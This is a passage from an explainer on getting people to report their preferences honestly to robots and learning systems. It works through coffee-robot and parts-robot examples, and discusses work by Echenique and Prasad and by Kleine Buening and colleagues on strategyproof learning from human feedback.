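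If the robot instead asks about all seven waits, from a list fixed beforehand, and again serves one of her choices at random, her answers no longer affect what she is asked. Each answer matters only if the robot picks that question, and then the honest answer gets her what she prefers. She averages 50/7, or about 7.1 points, if she answers honestly. If she pretends that her limit is 15 minutes, she averages 45/7, or about 6.4, because she would turn down the 20-minute coffee.

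In exchange, the robot learns more slowly. If it can ask only three questions and fixes them in advance at 10, 20 and 30 minutes, it learns that her limit is somewhere between 20 and 30. Three adaptive questions, answered honestly, would have narrowed it to a five-minute range. The gap widens with precision, because doubling the precision takes one more adaptive question but about twice as many fixed ones.

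Echenique and Prasad show that a learner can sometimes keep the faster method. In the lottery example, the experimenter bases the payment only on the last question, and the higher the sum the person claimed to need, the less likely she is to receive it. Under their assumptions, a person whose true value is one of the listed sums then overstates it by exactly one step, and the experimenter can correct for that. They also give a method for learning how likely someone thinks various events are. It needs only slightly more questions than the fastest methods, and the person can gain almost nothing by lying.

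They offer a slower method for preferences in general. The learner lists candidate sets of preferences, works out the best option for each, and has the person compare these options one after another, keeping the winner each time. She receives the final winner, so a false answer can only leave her with something she likes less. But the list gets very long, reaching 10,000 candidates for a robot learning four preferences at ten levels each.

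These methods all assume that the person cares only about what she receives at the end of the questions. If the coffee robot later used her answers to decide how long it could make her wait, she would have a reason to understate her limit, even on a fixed list. The robot can remove that reason by promising to bring fresh coffee whenever it would take less than her stated limit, because a false limit would then get her the wrong coffee.

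### When several people answer

When a robot serves several people, they may also want different things from it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study systems trained on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They call a method strategyproof if each person does best by answering honestly, whatever the others say. The existing methods they examined are not strategyproof, and in one of them a single person who exaggerates can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

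The two workers who shared a parts robot ended up answering 20 and 0 because it averaged their answers. Suppose they really want 10 and 6 parts per minute, a third colleague wants 20, and the robot uses the middle answer instead of the average. It delivers 10, which is what one of the two workers wants. The colleague who wants 20 can't raise that by exaggerating, because his answer is already above the middle, and the worker who wants 6 can't lower it by saying 0. Nobody gains by lying, and the robot learns all three true preferences.

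Using the middle answer serves the group somewhat less well than averaging honest answers would. If each worker's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from the pace they want, the average gives a pace of 12 and a total dissatisfaction of 36 + 4 + 64 = 104. The middle answer gives 16 + 0 + 100 = 116, about 12% worse. But the robot would only get a total of 104 if the workers answered honestly.

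In general the loss can be much larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic result that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Taking the middle answer avoids this loss only with an extra assumption, roughly that the robot can adjust each aspect of its behaviour independently of the others.

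Their own method takes the middle value for each aspect and plans cautiously to allow for errors in its estimates. Those errors still let people gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when each person answers four times as many questions. The limit also depends on how well the questions cover everything the robot might do, including behaviour nobody wants, because a lie could push the robot towards any of it. A robot that asks only the questions it expects to be most informative may leave gaps where people can still gain by lying.

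With one person, k is 1 and the guaranteed loss disappears. But Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the questions are fixed in advance, so their result doesn't protect a robot that adapts its questions to the answers, like the one with the coffee. A car has even less protection, because it can't make only one of its probes count. Each nudge startles or delays the driver as it happens, and she can tell straight away whether refusing worked.
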